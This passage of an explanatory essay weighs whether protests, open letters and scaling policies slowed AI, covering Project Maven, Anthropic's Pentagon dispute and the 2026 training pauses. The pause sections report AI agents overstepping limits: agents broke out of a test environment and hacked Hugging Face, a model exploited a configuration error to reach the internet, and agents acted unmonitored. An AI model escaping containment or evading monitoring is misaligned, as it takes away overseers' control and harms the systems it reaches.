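Copies of the datasets kept circulating after the originals were withdrawn. For *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (2021), Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC or an older collection. They found that researchers had cleaned up the withdrawn collections and passed them on under new names, and that models already trained on the photographs were still available to download. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* describes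 hundreds of papers built on such data. Some of those papers must have been under way when the originals disappeared, so not all of them show researchers ignoring a withdrawal. Repackaged copies often carry no notice of the withdrawal, and a student who downloads one may never find out.

Whether continued use matters depends on the objection. The most popular descendant of Tiny Images is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 labelled pictures that students worldwide use to learn machine learning. Its ten categories include frogs, ships and lorries, so the complaint about slurs doesn't apply to it. A cleaned copy of MS-Celeb-1M still contains people's faces, and cleaning only makes it more useful for training the software that critics object to.

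Face recognition researchers also found substitutes. In 2021 a Chinese group released WebFace260M, again collected from the web, with 260 million photographs of about four million people, 26 times as many photographs as MS-Celeb-1M. The withdrawals ended the official distribution of three collections and taught later researchers to write more careful licences, but there is no sign that they slowed face recognition. Peng and colleagues proposed that someone maintain a dataset for as long as people use it. The *State of AI Ethics Report* points out that such work is hard to fund because academics get credit for new results, not for maintenance.

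### Google and Project Maven

Google was a contractor on Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme begun in 2017 to find people and vehicles in drone video with AI. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned over the contract. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It published its AI principles the same month, and EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) traces them to this outcry. The principles ruled out weapons, some kinds of surveillance and technology that violates human rights. *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* notes that this set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft.

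The staff's influence is unusually clear here because the software worked well enough for the Pentagon to want more of it. Leaked emails also showed that Google executives had hoped the business would grow from about $15 million to as much as $250 million a year. The protesters had leverage that outside critics lack. AI researchers were scarce, competitors were eager to hire them, and the contract was tiny compared with Google's annual revenue of more than $100 billion.

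The project continued without Google. Palantir, a data analysis company with close ties to the military, took over a central part of it, and Amazon and Microsoft also worked on it. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Losing Google may have delayed the project by some months, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

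Google's restraint lasted longer, though it was never complete. In 2022 the company won a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. On 4 February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance. The deleted passage had the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025). Google also replaced its promise not to build technology that contravenes human rights with a promise of due diligence to "align with" them. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new promise almost meaningless.

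Two Google executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, attributed the decision to drop the company's pledge not to use AI for weapons to global competition in an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape", according to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration. Staff had also lost some of their power. In 2024, Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government, which it would have been much less likely to do in 2018.

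The ethical objection to AI weapons was the same in 2025 as in 2018, but military customers were offering more money and rivals were already taking it. By August 2026, Grok and ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's own AI portal, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The staff protest kept Google out of openly military AI for about six years and moved the Maven work to other companies.

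### Anthropic's limits on military use

In 2026 the same programme was the subject of another dispute. The Maven Smart System had been using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help analyse intelligence. This time the company itself had set limits on the model's use, and its customer demanded that it drop them.

Anthropic had no general objection to military work and refused only two uses. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive wrote that Claude was already helping with intelligence, operational planning and cyber operations, and called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy. The company refused to support mass surveillance of people in the United States, because AI can assemble legally purchased records of someone's movements and browsing into a complete picture of their life. It also refused to support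 fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. Amodei objected to these mainly because present models are not reliable enough, though he wrote that such weapons "may prove critical" one day. Both refusals restricted how customers could use Claude, whereas some companies restricted the release of their strongest models.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its timeline on a court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to agree, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products the next day, about an hour before the deadline.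 Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk and forbade military contractors to do any business with it. According to Amodei, no American company had received that label before.

#### Who took the work

Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the contract has more safeguards than Anthropic's had and rules out mass domestic surveillance and the use of OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons. But Scientific American reported that OpenAI had at first accepted the Pentagon's terms and added protections against surveillance only after pressure from the public and its own staff. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

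If OpenAI's limits hold, Anthropic's refusal and the protest that followed spread some of Anthropic's restrictions to a competitor, but critics doubt that the limits will hold. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had offered no proof of what the contract forbids, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that the limits permit anything technically legal, a category that US governments have stretched before to cover mass surveillance. This is a serious weakness, because Anthropic had objected to surveillance that the law allows.

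The Pentagon took longer to replace Claude than it had seemed to take to replace Google. In March, when the military was using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to begin the change, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). An order of 6 March gave the department 180 days, which ran out in early September. On 10 September Emil Michael, the official in charge of defence research, said about 90% of the classified work had moved and Maven had switched months before. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, faster than both. Michael had led the failed negotiations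 with Anthropic, so he had a reason to praise its replacements. In early October BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

The military therefore needed about seven months to replace one supplier. No public evidence shows that this delayed any surveillance programme or autonomous weapon. Anthropic had said that, to its knowledge, its two exceptions had not hindered the armed forces' use of Claude. The department now buys from several companies, so losing any one of them would have less effect. The dispute may have contributed to that change, though Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the quarrel.

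#### Where the dispute stands

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the courts have split. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, together with Trump's ban and the order to contractors, and found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

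Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Vincent reported on 21 October that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

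The outcome matters most because it will affect how much a company loses by refusing. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, whereas Google gave up a small contract in 2018 and the government did not punish it. Other companies will be much less willing to set limits if a customer can do them that much damage. But winning in court would not restore Anthropic's military work. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that even Judge Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to reject the company's terms and buy from someone else.

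## Whether calls for a pause slowed large AI models

The campaigns against face recognition and military contracts were about what companies sold and to whom. Since 2019, other critics and some companies have tried to slow the development of the most capable AI models. A company can train a model without releasing it, and can release it without publishing how it was made. Restraint in training, release or publication has often left the other two unchanged.

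### GPT-2 and its copies

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs of English. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. OpenAI published a paper on the method but released only a small version of the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media. OpenAI released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the delay was a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

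OpenAI had kept back its training data and code, but its paper included enough detail for other researchers to repeat the work. In August 2019 two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size, which they said cost about $50,000 in computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also trained a copy but decided not to release it after people concerned about safety argued with him. By November other groups had released larger models, as OpenAI acknowledged. The public therefore waited about six months for a model of this size, three months less than OpenAI had planned.

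OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse during those months. The delay might have prevented some misuse, but no large increase followed the full release, so GPT-2 was probably less dangerous than the company had feared.

OpenAI's caution about releasing GPT-2 did not slow its training of larger models. In 2020 it announced GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. OpenAI described the method in a paper but let customers use the model only through its own servers. It said this made misuse easier to stop and would also help pay for its research. Because restricting access also made commercial sense, it is hard to say how much of the decision came from concern about safety.

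Staged release also depends on keeping the model secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service. Someone leaked the model 12 days later.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked whether language models could be too big. Two of its authors worked at Google when they wrote it. The paper argued that training such models used a great deal of energy, that nobody could properly document so much training text, and that the text overrepresented some people. GPT-2's training data, for example, came from pages linked on Reddit, where 67% of American users were men. The paper also argued that these models string words together without reference to meaning, and that readers mistake the result for understanding. It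 recommended weighing the costs before training a model and collecting only as much data as developers could document.

Google first responded by restricting the criticism. In late 2020 it told Timnit Gebru, who had also co-written the Gender Shades audit, to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff from it. She set conditions for complying, and Google ended her employment. Two months later it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, another co-author.

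Google also kept building bigger models. In April 2022 it announced PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, roughly three times as many as GPT-3. A common estimate of the computing needed to train a model of this type is six calculations per parameter for each word or part of a word in the training data. For PaLM, that gives

6 × (5.4 × 10¹¹) × (7.8 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴

calculations, about eight times as many as for GPT-3.

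Parameter counts leveled off for a while after 2022, and a finding about training data explains this better than the critics' influence does. In March 2022, researchers at Google's sister company DeepMind showed that most large models were too big for the amount of text used to train them. Their Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed one with 280 billion because they had trained it on over four times as much text. Developers then put more of their computing into data, which was close to the opposite of what the critics had recommended.

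The paper had more influence on researchers outside the leading companies. In 2022, a large international collaboration released a model called BLOOM, with detailed documentation of its training text and an estimate of its carbon emissions. Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who had both co-written the paper, took part, so the connection is fairly direct. BLOOM was still about as large as GPT-3. The leading companies became less open. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, its training data or the computing power used in training, citing both competition and safety.

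### The six-month pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, counts more than 30,000 signatures.

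No leading laboratory agreed to the pause. Google said in May 2023 that it was already training Gemini, but it did not announce Gemini Ultra until December. Outsiders believe Gemini Ultra was the first model to take more computing to train than GPT-4, so the gap between the two releases does not show that all the laboratories paused. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He also said the letter missed most of the technical nuance about where to pause, and OpenAI had good reasons to wait regardless of the letter, since a much larger model needs more chips and data.

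#### Computing, money and models

Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train the largest models grew four to five times a year from 2010 to 2024. It puts GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations and Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶. That is a 24-fold increase in 28 months. Growth of four times a year would have produced a 25-fold increase, and growth of five times a year a 43-fold one. At the faster rate, Grok 4 arrived about four months late. But companies no longer publish these figures, and errors in the estimates could easily account for that gap. The data rule out a large, lasting slowdown but not a short one.

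Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024* found that private investment in generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, and that developers released 149 large general-purpose models, more than twice as many as the year before. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and would have attracted investors with or without the letter. Because the totals grew so fast, they cannot show whether the letter deterred some investors.

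Some signatories went on building models. Musk had registered xAI about two weeks before the letter appeared, and released its first model that November. Critics accused him in particular of wanting time to catch up. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, also signed, and his company released a language model in April. Neither company is known to have trained anything more powerful than GPT-4 during the six months, so both probably kept to the letter's terms, but only because they were not yet able to train such a model.

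#### Public debate and policy

Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, later said he had not expected companies to stop, because competition had become so intense. Another signatory, Olle Häggström, told Analytics India Magazine that he did not consider the letter a failure, because it had made AI risk a public issue. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) similarly concluded that the organisers had failed to get a pause but had helped make deep fears about AI respectable.

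The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. During those months, millions of people also used ChatGPT for the first time, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google to warn about the technology, so the two polls can't show how much of the rise was due to the letter calling for a pause.

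There is better evidence that the letter affected politicians. In April 2023, a group of members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI law responded to it directly. They rejected some of its more alarming statements but shared its central concern, and asked European and American leaders to call a summit on AI. Britain hosted the first such summit that November, but the British government had its own reasons, including a wish to lead on the subject. The lawmakers' response therefore doesn't show that the letter caused the summit.

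The US and the EU regulated the kind of model the letter was about, but neither stopped anyone from training one. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's law requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations to assess and reduce serious risks.

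### From outside critics to company staff

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Signers included Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. The statement gathered more than 100,000 signatures within weeks.

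This statement's effect is harder to test than the 2023 letter's because the statement gives no date or amount of computing. Google and Anthropic released stronger models the following month, but neither company called its model superintelligent, so the releases were not what the signatories wanted to ban. No government appears to have enacted the ban.

The next large appeal came on 28 July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development if that became necessary, but they did not ask for an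 immediate pause.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours of one another on 12 September. Musk and Altman were among those who backed the idea after Amodei called for it. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

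The critics of 2023 and 2025 had said much of this for years, but the companies changed their position after several of their own models broke out of test environments. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* also raises the possibility that the slowdown is a strategic retreat. A leading company could gain from rules that bind its rivals, so its support for shared limits is weaker evidence of concern than a sacrifice it makes alone.

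### Promises to stop at a danger threshold

Some companies had already promised to pause under certain conditions. A company names a dangerous capability in advance, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the capability, the company must add certain safeguards before going further. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set risk thresholds and, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below them.

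Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety, published the first such policy in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. According to the revision record in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company decided in October 2024 that a model able to copy itself and survive without human help would trigger more tests instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards.

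On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed its next security standard so that it no longer required protecting a model from theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic argued that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. That may be right, but a company that writes its own standard can also change it just before it applies.

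No public record shows that the original pledge halted training. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would help people make weapons, so it added filters and tighter security before releasing the model. This is largely how the policy was supposed to work, since the prospect of a pause gave the company a reason to have safeguards ready. The pledge seems to have affected Anthropic's spending on safety but not the timing of its training.

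#### The 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. An executive quoted by Semafor said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

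The version in force since July 2026 still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that the model will not cause a catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
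- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless, the situation that worries many critics most. Under the policy, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but is not obliged to. As in the middle range of Grace's model, the least worried company can release the others from their commitments.

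The July revision also made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic counts two years' worth of progress in one year as a dramatic acceleration. It now says the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles keep the overall pace of progress constant.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But a promise to stop is only useful if it holds when stopping requires a sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had been tested in that way.

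### Restricted and withdrawn models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but, citing its hacking ability, gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The model was already trained, so this delayed only access, for about two months. On 9 June the company made Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, generally available, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

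The delay gave defenders a head start, but its value depends on how far ahead of the trend the model was. Epoch AI judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If Fable 5 matched Mythos at exploiting flaws, the public still got access to that capability about five months earlier than the trend would have predicted, except where safeguards blocked it.

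Three days after Anthropic launched its two most advanced models, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw them. The models worked and had just gone on sale, so the rival explanations that complicate most cases do not apply here. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) adds that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials forced Anthropic's withdrawal within days, which critics without legal power had not managed to do in years. However, the withdrawal lasted only 19 days, until 1 July, and there is no public evidence that it stopped any training.

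### The training pauses of 2026

Companies halted some training in the second half of 2026, more than three years after the letter calling for a pause. OpenAI announced two stoppages and Anthropic announced a delay.

| Announced | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks; the largest run was still on hold on 18 August |
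| OpenAI, September | Training of its most advanced models | Sales of existing models | Until 1 October, a week or so |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | Work on security and alignment | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the August pause. In July, the company's AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the pause might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model because of its hacking skill.

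The interruption at OpenAI is the best evidence that a danger threshold has helped to halt training. OpenAI stopped some work immediately after the Hugging Face incident, before it decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, so the incident alone would have caused part of the interruption. The threshold then kept further Astra work on hold until OpenAI had moved it to more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its safety policy now that its models were reaching the thresholds.

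The threshold delayed the release only briefly. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, that Astra was Critical, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company released the model two days later, with stronger safeguards. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki's view that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer.

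The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had tightened its controls on internet access only weeks earlier. The company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. By November the company had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

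Anthropic's delay is different because, according to Amodei, no accident prompted it. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The conditions in its scaling policy do not appear to have triggered any of this. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes a postponement until at least January, so its full length is not yet known.

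#### How much the pauses cost

If the computing power used for training grows by a factor of 4.5 each year, a company that falls two weeks behind has about 6% less than it would have had, since 4.5 raised to the power 2/52 is about 1.06. A six-week delay would leave it with about 16% less, and the six-month pause requested in 2023 would have left it with about 53% less. These figures may be too high, because chip deliveries and data centre construction continue during a pause, which lets a company make up some of the lost time afterwards.

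Permanent safeguards may slow AI work more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run whatever it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, this leaves about a sixth less computing for the work itself, whereas a two-week pause takes up 4% of a year. Like the containment rules after Asilomar, the safeguards may outlast the pause that led to them.

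They also seem to have fixed real faults. Reuters reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems, and that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company repaired before it resumed training. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found a way for agents to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI says it has closed this gap, but the evaluators have not checked.

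Accidents explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses better than any letter, as with the 2014 pause on pathogen research. Critics had argued for years that companies might lose control of their models, and OpenAI acted after some of its agents escaped. The earlier arguments may still have shaped the response, because OpenAI had a policy with a "Critical" level to consult. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and said companies should have to document their safety precautions before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

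Competition still works against a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus that no laboratory can risk stopping alone, and Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, notes that other forces still favour acceleration. The pauses so far show that one company can stop for a few weeks, but not that it could stop for six months.

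### The Fields medallists and famous problems

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration objecting to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. Tao (2026) posted it on his website in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accepted that AI can now solve major open problems, but argued that the purpose of solving a problem is to understand the mathematics behind it. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that the declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest problems.

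More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, but mathematicians were not unanimous. Gowers (2026), himself a medallist, explained his decision in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that understanding is what matters but expects people to reach it by interpreting what AI produces, as they already do with human proofs too long for any one person to absorb.

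Companies kept working on famous problems after the declaration. On 6 October, 25 days later, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results. An AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem, followed in November.

The October release is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI may have obtained many of the results before the declaration. The release shows that the company was still willing to publish them, but not whether it changed what its researchers worked on next. Counting later announcements would not settle this either, because more capable models solve more problems, and the number could keep rising even if companies had become more reluctant to pursue famous problems.

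The medallists also had little to bargain with. Google's staff could threaten to leave in 2018, and a funder can refuse a grant, but an AI company doesn't need mathematicians' permission to attempt a problem that anyone can read. A famous problem is also an attractive test, because outsiders already know it is hard and a computer can check the proof. Mathematicians have more control over what their journals publish and whom their departments hire, so any effect of the declaration is more likely to be on those decisions than on how companies train their models.

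## Whether safety advocacy has sped up AI capabilities

AI companies carried on much as before after the Fields medallists' declaration, so at worst it had no effect. Safety advocates face a more serious charge, that they helped to bring about the technology they feared. Many of the people who make it are worried about AI themselves. Their argument has three premises:

- Warnings about very powerful AI convinced some people that it was possible and important, and those people founded laboratories, paid for them and went to work in them.
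- Safety researchers in the laboratories then developed techniques that made AI products better, which attracted customers and investors.
- Without them, other people would not have done the same things nearly as soon.

If all three claims are true, safety advocacy shortened the time to powerful AI systems. There is good evidence about where the founders and techniques came from. The dispute is mostly about how much longer these systems would have taken without that advocacy.

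### The founders and their first investors

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do the mental tasks people typically can. Legg had worried about the dangers for years. In 2011 he called AI the "number 1 risk for this century", according to NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*. He told TIME that he often raised the risks in conversation to see how people reacted, because many found the subject "completely bonkers".

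Concern about AI also helped DeepMind raise money. Legg and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, their first major investor, through a conference run by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky, a writer, had long warned that a superintelligent machine could destroy humanity. LittleSis, a database of powerful people and organisations, also lists Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn among the early owners. Musk said in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not to make a profit. When Google bought DeepMind that year, it agreed to set up a safety and ethics board. But the company had other origins besides fear of AI. Hassabis had designed computer games and studied the brain, and he wanted to use AI for science.

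The evidence about OpenAI is more direct. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They announced OpenAI that December. Musk was rich and feared AI, so Altman had a reason to present the project this way. If that was his motive, the warnings still helped to raise the money. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai" and had helped DeepMind get funded, though he may have been teasing an opponent.

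*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders were not taking safety seriously and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some former employees also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Tallinn led the first funding round of $124 million in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent effective altruist, led the second round of $580 million a year later.

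Those two rounds came to about 0.5% of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But early money matters more than its share suggests, because later investors had a working company to look at. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, puts its value after the first day of trading at $1.75 trillion. By then the company had more than 5,000 employees and had warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

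So warnings brought founders, money and staff into AI development. Each new laboratory was also partly a response to the one before, since Altman and Musk distrusted Google's control of DeepMind and the Amodeis distrusted Altman. A warning that a dangerous technology is coming can convince people that someone more careful should build it first. This mechanism differs from Vinsel's, in which warnings advertise a product to investors.

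### How much sooner the models came

In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an interview with Patel, Legg said, "I think we have accelerated capabilities", but added that much of the work would have happened before long anyway. He said researchers often find, just as they are about to publish, that someone else has had a similar idea. DeepMind's program AlphaGo changed some people's minds about AI, but DeepMind had nothing to do with ImageNet, the image collection that had earlier drawn a lot of investment into the field.

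The size of language models gives a rough idea of OpenAI's lead. A year after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion parameters, about 11 times as many. At that pace, somebody would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion in early 2021, about eight months after OpenAI did. But Microsoft had by then invested $1 billion in OpenAI and could learn from GPT-2, so without OpenAI the pace might have been slower.

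Google's record suggests a longer delay. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, in 2017. By 2021 they had a capable chatbot, which the company kept from the public until OpenAI's ChatGPT alarmed its executives in late 2022. Google could build such a product but perhaps lacked a strong enough reason to release it. Its internal plans from those years would be the best evidence of when it would have released one without a competitor.

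People concerned about safety also did some of the capability research. In January 2020, ten OpenAI researchers published measurements of how predictably language models improve with more parameters, data and computing power. Four of them later co-founded Anthropic. The paper gave companies a reason to expect that a larger model would be worth its cost.

### From a safety technique to a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, began as a response to a safety problem. A machine given a badly specified goal may do something its designers never wanted. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but people can often tell which of two answers is better.

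The basic method has three steps:

1. A model gives two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. Researchers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict such choices by giving every answer a score.
3. They adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores. They also penalise it for drifting too far from how it originally wrote, because otherwise it may learn to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

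If the reward model gives answer A a score of a and answer B a score of b, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. When a person picks the answer with the lower predicted chance, training adjusts the two scores to raise that answer's chance next time.

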